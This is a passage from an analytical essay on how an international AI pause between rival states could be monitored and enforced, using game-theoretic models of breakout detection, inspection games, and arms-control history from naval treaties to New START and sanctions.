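| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The detection probability needed to deter stays at 32%, but the inspectorate has less and less time to achieve it, so the cost of monitoring rises. At month 18.9, the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, and the cost equals each country's whole gain from the pause. By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would be left with 0.70 and would rather race for 1.0. The gap between the two countries' AI systems is still the same as on the first day, so it is a poor guide to whether the agreement can last.

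A fixed deadline for detection can fail for the same reason. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breakout within a year, which is soon enough at the start. A follower that breaks out in month 12 catches up 8.6 months later. Inspectors who find the breakout after ten months have met the deadline, but the follower is already ahead.

Gan offers the model as a test for proposals such as Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 19 months the example can support. Gan chose the example's values for illustration, so the 19-month limit is not a prediction of when Plan A would fail. The table below shows how much the limit changes with the cost of monitoring and the time a country needs to restart its program.

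| Cost of monitoring | No delay in restarting | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never supportable | Never supportable | Never supportable |

At double the cost, the countries would pay for at most 0.028 findings a month, which is too few to deter a breakout even at the start. At half the cost and with no delay in restarting work, the agreement lasts until the planned restart is so close that a breakout would no longer have time to succeed. At the original cost, each month needed to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. A country that wants a long pause may therefore have to keep its chips and research staff ready to resume work, although this might also make its rival nervous.

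Other terms can make support last longer. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, support would end at month 10.9, so slower compute growth should extend it. Better security also helps, because halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the initial window from 12 to 14.9 months.

Gan also considers a treaty that commits both countries to the same safety research. In one illustration, the research cuts the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%. That makes cooperation more valuable relative to cheating, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

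### Rivals that are closer to equal

A large lead gives the leader time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin.

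If the two countries have equally capable AI, a country that breaks out of the agreement takes the lead at once. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's example with equal compute, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive. If it takes nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12 months, until month 12.4. Evenly matched countries may therefore find a pause hardest to keep, even though they may have the strongest reason to want one.

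Support for a pause also ends sooner when the two sides have unequal prospects in an open race. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control instead of half, the follower gains less from a pause on the existing terms and has more reason to break out. Support then ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader expects 60%.

### When a finding would not lead to a response

A finding deters a secret advance only if the other country would act on it, as it would with the payoffs in the running example. Those payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries pause and a 40% risk if both race. But the risk from racing is much higher in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time.

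Monitoring seems to work best when a race is dangerous enough to be worth avoiding but safe enough that the leader would resume it. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, but growing compute ends the agreement at month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, so that a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that support for it ends almost immediately.

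The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. If being first to build such AI is what matters, the follower gains much less than T by breaking out, and its temptation to do so is weaker than the model assumes.

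Some of the model's simplifications make the agreement look too durable. Gan points out that a cheat would lose less from being caught late if a catastrophe could happen before the end of the game or if governments discounted the future, so deterrence would need more monitoring. The model also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier. I would rely more on the direction of these effects than on any of the dates.

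### Random inspections

In Gan's model, countries buy a rate of findings. Real inspectorates have limited staff and must decide when and where to send them. Inspection games, which began with studies of arms control in the 1960s, model that choice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test extended to cases where the evidence comes from someone who may be acting strategically to avoid detection.

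*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs the operator €1.20. In equilibrium the operator checks 5% of passengers, which makes the expected fine equal to the ticket price, so passengers gain nothing on average by riding without a ticket. Even so, 2% of them do. If everyone paid, checks would only lose money and the operator would stop them, and then passengers would stop paying.

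An inspectorate can avoid this problem through inspector leadership, which means announcing the probability of inspection and committing to inspect at random, even when it expects to find nothing. The inspected party then has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection is high enough. Avenhaus's condition for arms control is the same as the one for a breakout. If a violator gains d when undetected and loses b when detected, the detection probability must be at least d/(b + d). With a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5, the minimum is again 32%.

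Random timing lets a few inspections cover a long period. Suppose a pause lasts 36 months, the response window stays at 12 months, and the inspectorate can carry out only one thorough inspection, at the end of year one, two or three. If the rival knows the date, it breaks out in another year and is not detected in time. If the inspectorate picks the year at random and keeps it secret, a breakout at the start of any year has a one-in-three chance of being detected in time, just above the threshold. With a six-month window there are six possible dates, and the inspectorate needs two inspections for the same odds.

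Once the rival has seen the only inspection take place, it no longer faces a surprise inspection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies this problem in a model where the inspected party can see how many inspections are left. In that model, the inspectorate's equilibrium plan does not depend on whether a violation has already gone undetected, which the inspectorate would not normally know.

If the inspectorate in this model can also commit to its random plan, the rival complies as long as inspections remain. After the last one, nothing deters the rival from violating the agreement. A separate lottery each year, with a one-in-three chance of an inspection, would avoid a known last inspection, but the inspectorate would not know its costs in advance.

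Surprise also shortens the time a violation stays hidden. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) consider a plant where a thorough check at the end of each year always reveals a violation, and inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. If the plant's operator can wait to see whether the visit has happened, the best date is the middle of the year, and a violation lasts six months before discovery. If the operator cannot observe the visit, inspectors do best to choose a random date in roughly the first 63% of the year, and the average time to discovery falls to 4.4 months. Adding a second observable visit instead would reduce it to four months, so keeping the date of one visit secret shortens the delay almost as much as adding another.

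Inspectors often have to give some warning. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but it may make some visits without notice. At fuel fabrication plants, operators submit their data almost in real time and inspectors arrive at random and at short notice, so operators have little opportunity to adjust the figures before a visit.

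### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has complied. Gan's model assumes that every finding is true, but the running example can show what happens if some are not. Suppose that a complying country faces a probability α that a false alarm leads its rival to resume racing. Compliance is then worth (1 − α)C + αR, and the deterrence condition becomes

p ≥ [(T − C) + α(C − R)]/(T − R).

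False alarms therefore raise the detection probability needed to deter a secret advance. They also make the pause less valuable, so the countries will buy less monitoring. The table adds both effects to Gan's example, assuming that one false alarm ends the pause for good and that α does not depend on how much monitoring the countries buy.

| Chance of a false alarm | Detection probability needed | When support for the pause ends |
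|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | Month 18.9 |
| 5% | 35% | About month 13.5 |
| 10% | 39% | About month 7.7 |
| 20% | 45% | Never supportable |

Inspectors who ignore weak evidence raise fewer false alarms but usually miss more violations. In Avenhaus's model, an inspectorate that can commit in advance to a false-alarm rate chooses the lowest one that still leaves the inspected party no reason to cheat. A higher rate would add false accusations without improving compliance.

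A second check can separate some false alarms from real violations. When the IAEA finds an anomaly in its seals or camera records, it verifies the material itself before concluding that any is missing. But this takes time. In the example, a month spent confirming each finding has the same effect as a month's delay in restarting, so support ends at month 14.8 even if the check removes every false alarm. That is much later than without the check if the chance of a false alarm would otherwise be 10%, but only about a month later if it would be 5%.

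## Why states refuse inspectors, and whether neutrality helps

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring limits how much of it rivals will accept. But governments have more often refused inspectors because the access that proves compliance also reveals secrets a rival could use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is a main reason states rarely agree to limit arms. They treat the cost of inspections as negligible compared with that of an arms race or a war.

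### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between two states, A and B. B could build new arms. A can respond with a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or it can offer B concessions in return for restraint. If A makes an offer, B decides in turn whether to admit A's monitors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to spend money on arming. An attempt to arm has a small chance of success, and everyone sees a successful attempt. A may also detect a failed one, and is more likely to if B has admitted the monitors. But the monitors also learn things about B that would help A in a war or an arms race.

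Without an agreement, B tries to arm and A either tolerates this or responds. Either outcome wastes resources, so an agreement could leave both states better off, but it has to meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is that B must expect to lose at least as much by cheating as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλD − k.

An attempt by B to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ. D is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. G is the total gain from the agreement, and so the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone sees a success, or if A detects a failed attempt.

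The security requirement is that A prefers keeping the agreement to exploiting what its monitors have learned. B can also break the agreement openly by expelling the monitors and then arming. An agreement is possible only if what A could get by attacking an exposed B, plus what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming, is no more than the total value the two are dividing.

Invented numbers can show how these requirements conflict. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 100 in total, and conflict would give A 60, give B 30 and destroy the other 10. A newly armed B could secure 80. Each attempt to arm takes a month, lowers B's payoff by 0.5 and succeeds 5% of the time, and δ is 0.99 a month. Coe and Vaynman's formulas then imply that A must not be able to get more than about 68 by attacking. In the table, A can detect nothing without B's help, and each percentage point added to the monthly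 chance of detection shifts a fixed amount of value from B to A in any conflict.

| Points shifted to A per percentage point of detection | Least monthly detection that deters B | Most that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | No limit |
| 0.25 | 18% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 16% |

In the last row, no level of access meets both requirements. The minimum rises down the table because a better-informed A insists on better terms, which leaves B with less to lose by cheating.

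The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could allow more monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Fear of secret cheating therefore can't by itself explain why arms control is rare. The result depends on checks being frequent enough that A can react before a cheat gets far.

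The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else the inspectors would see. Plants that make the nuclear material for bombs are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, looks much like testing conventional explosives and could happen on many military bases. Inspectors checking a ban on that step would have to visit those bases and would learn a lot about the rest of the armed forces.

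### What rivals could limit without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and the United States and Iraq after 1990.

After the First World War, the naval powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Neither treaty required inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another". Spies could miss a ship slightly over the tonnage limit, but the Admiralty was confident it would notice a large excess. The treaties held back competition in big ships until the mid-1930s.

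The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so spies could not judge how strong a rival might soon become. Inspectors could have helped. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely under the Treaty of Versailles, and Britain and France thought the supervision had worked.

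France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused. Its stocks of some war material were dangerously low, and inspectors would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had reason to hide the shortages from France as well as from its rivals. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against German attack, and France would have had reason to doubt that promise if it had known about them. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines through inspections.

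In a 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make concealment harder for the Soviet Union but would expose more American secrets. According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1963 paper for the American arms control agency judged that the Soviet Union mainly worried that inspectors would find targets for a strike on its forces.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. The SALT I agreements of 1972 avoided the problem by limiting launchers, which satellites could count, instead of missiles.

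Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for this success, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, put more weight on changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and weapons, so a photograph of a launch pad did not show which it was for. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The satellites and the changes in the rockets probably both mattered, because better photographs help only if analysts can identify what is in them.

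Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which were small and traveled on mobile launchers. In the first talks on banning them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later negotiators narrowed the access inspectors would have. One Soviet plant assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would not. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's design. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed intrusive inspections, but only for a set period.

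Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the risk, deciding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The evidence is weak here because Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off partly by what officials thought of it at the time. Officials who want a treaty for other reasons may persuade themselves that the risks of inspection are acceptable.

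### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, both sides at times accepted inspections in principle but could not agree on how many. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It had been asking for 12 to 20 visits a year. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) shows that the United States was prepared to accept eight to ten in December 1962. It went down to seven in February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

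Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official history of the test-ban talks. Kennedy offered any reasonable safeguard against spying on the way to a site, but conceded that a tremor might occur near a sensitive defense installation. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

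Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. As a rough illustration, suppose that instruments record 20 unidentified tremors a year and one of them is a secret test. Three inspections at random would have a 15% chance of visiting the right site, and seven would have a 35% chance. In the running example, where deterrence requires a 32% chance of detection, only seven would be enough. But if a useful weapons program needed three tests a year, three inspections would have a 40% chance of visiting at least one of them. The number of inspections needed therefore depends on how much harm a single undetected test would do, which seismology cannot settle.

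### Technologies that look civilian

Vaynman and Volpe use two features of a technology to explain why states accept inspectors for some technologies and not others. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

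| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements that rely on national intelligence or tightly limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

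Nuclear plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so states need inspectors to tell which. But the inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's defenses. West German officials complained in 1967 that the Soviet Union might use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but raised no broader military concern. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

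Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone". The one important agreement in that cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to settle such questions could disclose too much.

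The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on Vaynman and Volpe's own grading of each technology as high or low. In some cases, such as hypersonic vehicles, states had other reasons not to want limits.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that governments try to restrict how states use it instead of what they possess. Daley is more hopeful about detection, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power, cooling and networks, which make it hard to hide. But the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, and a monitor who checks what it is being used for may also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power.

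### What a neutral inspectorate changes

A neutral inspectorate could examine everything and tell the rival only its verdict, which would reassure the rival without revealing the inspected state's secrets. In the numerical example, the upper limit on access would disappear. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off altogether, provided both sides trust it. The inspected state has to believe that the inspectorate will keep its secrets. The rival has to believe the verdict without seeing the evidence, and the verdict gets harder to check as the inspectorate withholds more.

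The Soviet Union did not trust a neutral inspectorate to monitor a test ban. Western drafts put a single administrator in charge of a worldwide detection system. According to the State Department, Khrushchev objected that this would subject the Soviet defense program "to the will of a third party". His government wanted a board of three members instead, and at one stage a veto over any inspection.

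The UN inspections in Iraq are the hardest case for the view that neutrality makes states accept inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and created a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to check this alongside the IAEA. The Arms Control Association explains that Iraq had to declare its programs and bore the burden of proof. The inspectors reported to the Council, which decided on sanctions. UNSCOM belonged to the UN, but it borrowed many of its experts from national governments and relied on them for intelligence about where to look.

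The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious of Iraq. It had concealed the extent of its nuclear program before the war, and it hid most of its biological program for years afterward. Much of this became known only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Meanwhile, the United States was supporting plots to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed Iraq's weapons programs, also guarded Saddam. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspectors' request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites that mattered both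 to weapons inspection and to Saddam's safety.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let none back for almost four years. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but many American officials took its obstruction as a sign that it was still hiding something. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), inspections eventually left Iraq largely disarmed, but nobody outside the country was convinced, and the United States invaded in 2003.

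Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. This probably overstates the case. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons programs after the invasion, reports that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions. Iraq also planned to resume its programs once sanctions ended, so a clean report would not have resolved the dispute for long. Still, the penetration of UNSCOM made Saddam's fear of inspectors reasonable and left the commission unable to give the guarantee expected of a neutral body.

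The UN later replaced UNSCOM with a commission that employed its inspectors directly. This made their loyalties clearer, but they were still citizens of particular countries and still needed governments to tell them where to look.

### Inspection by the rival itself

Rivals can do without a trusted third party if they inspect each other. The New START treaty limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026. Each side could send its own inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Each government saw the evidence for itself and could respond to abuse by restricting the other's visits.

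According to Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included an intelligence component. Both governments quietly accepted this, so neither had to pretend that the inspectors were neutral. Under New START, inspectors mostly counted weapons at declared bases that satellites had already photographed, so a visit gave away relatively little.

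Mutual inspection works best between two sides that can offer each other similar access. Iraq could not have asked to inspect American bases in return. Mutual inspection also leaves each side to reach its own conclusions instead of producing a common finding, and it depends on relations between the rivals. New START inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

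Given the same access, a rival's inspectors give their government more useful information than a discreet neutral inspectorate would pass on. A treaty that relies on mutual inspection therefore has to limit inspectors' access narrowly. When verification requires wide access, rivals have more to gain from using a neutral body, but also more to lose if one of them infiltrates it.

### Separating the verdict from the secret

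Daley argues that promises of discretion are not enough, and that a monitoring system should have "filterability", meaning that it can establish whether a state is complying without collecting or passing on anything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. The sensor proposed for the Soviet missile plant is an early example. Researchers have tried to do the same for nuclear warheads with "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm what they need to know without seeing a warhead's design. Others are working on comparable checks for AI chips.

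It is hard to guarantee that monitoring will reveal only what an agreement requires. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that the inspected state needs proof of what an instrument can collect, and the monitoring state may have to reveal how the instrument works to provide it. Data that is harmless on its own can also become revealing when combined. Daley gives the example of an agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs to a jointly governed secretariat. Even if each report contained little detail, a series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records, the reports might reveal much more, and a rival could store the data and analyze it later with better AI.

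Better monitoring can therefore leave less room for agreement. In the numerical example with a shift of 0.25, B could safely accept between 18% and 32% monthly detection. If new software raises detection by half for the same access but doubles what A learns about everything else, that range shrinks to between 19% and 24%. If the software triples what A learns about everything else, no detection rate is acceptable. Software that improved detection more than it improved spying would widen the range.

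Daley expects domestic politics to make this worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement there point to the uncertainty and demand stricter verification, which revives the fear of spying. During the test-ban debates, opponents stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

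Daley recommends limits on how long monitors keep data, independent attempts to defeat the system before anyone relies on it, and joint technical tests before the two governments settle into fixed positions. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it is still "conjecture" whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a determined state.

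### When adversaries accept intrusive checks

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements signed since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure how it will behave. States that had trusted each other without a formal agreement then hedge by signing one with light monitoring. States that had expected each other to cheat may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive checks.

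The running example gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a government intends to comply and thinks its rival either will comply too or will cheat whatever happens. Inspections always catch a cheat in time, but they lower the government's payoff by 0.15 because they expose secrets. If the government thinks the rival is less than 10% likely to comply, it prefers to race. Between 10% and about 62%, it prefers an agreement with inspections. Above that, it prefers to trust the rival and keep its secrets. A new leader or a domestic crisis can raise a very low estimate into the middle range without convincing anyone that the rival has become trustworthy.

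Vaynman thinks something like this helped produce the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were trying to interpret Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in that year's elections. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's own advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

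Upheaval might not be enough if leaders see little need for an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that today's great powers are not alarmed enough by the consequences of failing to agree, and that each fears that if it looks too eager, the other will demand concessions on other issues. Better inspection procedures would not change that. The Cuban missile crisis alarmed Kennedy and Khrushchev, and within ten months they had agreed to ban the nuclear tests they could monitor without inspectors.

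## From a finding to a penalty

Several bodies review an inspector's evidence before a state is penalized for a breach. At the IAEA, inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 member states. The board votes on whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that every country must enforce, but this takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. If the offender later complies again, inspectors have to confirm it.

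Inspectors work with measurements, but the board and the Council consist of governments, which also weigh alliances and the drawbacks of acting. A case can stall at any stage. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each of three stages, only 34% of cases would end in a penalty. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) quotes the American strategist Fred Iklé, who warned in the early 1960s that detecting violations is not enough, because the consequences alone determine whether the violator gains.

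### What a penalty adds

Let F be the penalty that a caught cheat pays on top of the resumed race. A breakout then yields R − F if the rival finds out in time and T otherwise, so compliance is at least as good if

C ≥ p(R − F) + (1 − p)T, which rearranges to p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + F).

In the running example, a penalty of 1 lowers the required detection probability from 32% to about 22% (0.7/3.2). The table compares this penalty with other responses to a timely finding.

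| What follows the finding | Caught cheat's payoff | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The other side keeps restraining and imposes no penalty | 3.2 | No level is enough |
| The other side keeps restraining and imposes a penalty of 1 | 2.2 | 70% |
| The race resumes | 1.0 | 32% |
| The race resumes, with an even chance of a penalty of 1 | 0.5 on average | 26% |
| The race resumes, with a certain penalty of 1 | 0.0 | 22% |

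A penalty is a poor substitute for a response by the victim. If the victim keeps restraining itself after the finding, a penalty below 0.7 deters nobody, even with perfect detection. A penalty can still restore deterrence when the cheat would keep much of its head start. Detection alone doesn't deter a cheat who still gets 2.5 after the race resumes, but with an added penalty of 1, a 41% chance of being caught is enough.

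Governments can't make up for weak monitoring with enormous penalties, because inspectors sometimes accuse a country that has complied. Suppose a complying country has a 10% chance of a false alarm, which restarts the race and triggers the penalty. With a penalty of 1, compliance is worth 2.25 on average, and inspectors need about a 30% chance of detecting cheating to deter it. If the penalty is above 13.5, compliance is worth less than the 1.0 from racing, so neither country would sign the agreement.

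### Why treaties rarely name a penalty

States delegate monitoring more readily than punishment. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos examines a random sample of 234 treaties and finds that 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve an intergovernmental organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) counts punishment provisions in the same sample.

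| Subject | Agreements in the sample | Share with punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 46% |
| Human rights | 41 | 44% |
| Security | 47 | 17% |
| Environment | 43 | 9% |

Even the 17% for security agreements is based on a generous count. Koremenos includes the Biological Weapons Convention because its members can complain to the Security Council, although the accused state or its ally may hold a veto there.

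The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions. Koremenos finds that the treaty needs enforcement, because its members are strongly tempted to cheat, and that none of its other provisions could take the place of punishment. She concludes that the members left punishment out on purpose, on the understanding that violators could still be punished. Leaving penalties unwritten lets governments treat a friend's violation more leniently than an enemy's.

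Koremenos looked for other treaties of this kind by building a statistical model that predicts which agreements should contain punishment provisions. The model predicted them in 14 agreements that lack them. One is the convention against the financing of terrorism, which the Security Council enforced through a separate resolution that included obligations for every state. The members of these 14 agreements differ more than usual in how democratic they are on two of the three measures Koremenos tried, which fits the idea that diverse groups prefer discretion. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty is not among the 14, so these results don't test the explanation for its lack of punishment provisions.

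Guzman (2003) argues in *The Design of International Agreements* that states choose weak terms because punishment between states is wasteful. When a company breaks a contract, a court makes it pay damages to the other party, so one side gains what the other loses. A state that breaks a treaty may lose its reputation or face sanctions, but its victim recovers little or nothing. States that think they or others might breach therefore have a reason to limit the damage a breach would do, even though this makes their promises less credible.

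In the running example, mutual restraint is worth 5.0 to the two sides together and mutual racing 2.0, so a breach that restarts the race reduces their joint payoff by 3.0. A penalty of 1 that nobody receives raises the joint loss to 4.0, so including it in the treaty is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a quarter of breaches. If the victim received the penalty instead, the joint loss would stay at 3.0, and preventing even a few breaches would justify it. The forfeited deposits that Druzin and Lehmann discuss could work this way. Guzman observes that states almost never agree to pay each other damages, but leaves open why.

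Koremenos's explanation implies that a government that breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty risks a serious penalty of unknown size, while Guzman's implies that the members may have accepted a weak penalty to avoid the losses a stronger one would cause. The sanctions on Iran since 2006 fit Koremenos's explanation better, but there are few other cases to test it against.

Penalties also have to be worth imposing after a breach. Koremenos notes that this is easier in trade, where the states that punish can profit from doing so, as they could under the International Coffee Agreements. Punishing another state for abusing its own citizens brings them no material gain. Sanctions over arms at least reduce a threat to the states that impose them, but each would prefer that others carry the burden.

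### Why governments overlook a breach

Governments that negotiated a treaty may be slow to admit that the other side is breaking it. Dodge argues that democratic leaders fear destroying an agreement they have invested in, and don't want to tell voters that they are less safe than before. In the 1930s Germany announced that its battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons, but it displaced 41,700. A British naval official who had helped negotiate the treaty limiting German ships said that the main safeguard against such a violation was "the good faith of the signatories". Britain began to grasp the scale of the deception only after sinking the ship and questioning the survivors.

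Clear evidence did not always lead to a quick response either. The United States discovered a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but took two years to declare it a violation of the treaty limiting missile defenses. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989, which Dodge attributes more to political change in Moscow than to American pressure. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. It waited two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission, while Russia expanded its banned activities. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

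Dodge, a critic of arms control, thinks the United States would probably be safer without treaties, and these cases favor that view more than a random selection would. They show that detection can fail to bring a violator back into compliance, but not that a harsher response would have succeeded or that the treaties were worthless while the violations continued.

A government can also have good reason to overlook a breach. If a minor violation lowers the victim's payoff from 2.5 to 2.2, but ending the agreement would lower it to 1.0, the victim does better by complaining and staying in. A rival that knows this can cheat in small steps without much risk. To deter small violations, the victim needs a response that lowers its own payoff by less than the violation does. Leaving the treaty is too drastic, since it also frees the violator from every limit it was still keeping.

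The veto protects the Council's permanent members and anyone they choose to shield. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each could block UN sanctions against itself, so F would have to come from somewhere else.

### Choosing a response

A government can threaten to resume racing without anyone's permission, but the threat works badly against small breaches. Trade sanctions can be milder, and governments can tighten them in steps. But they hurt exporters and consumers in the countries that impose them, and the target can often find other trading partners.

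Scholars disagree about how often sanctions succeed. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged about a third of some 200 cases at least partly successful. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of that work and accepted only five, often because he thought military force had decided the outcome. Both counts probably miss many threats that worked without being carried out. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this matters a great deal for nuclear weapons, because the prospect of American sanctions discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs. The countries that went ahead tended to have the least to lose, so sanctions on them look ineffective.

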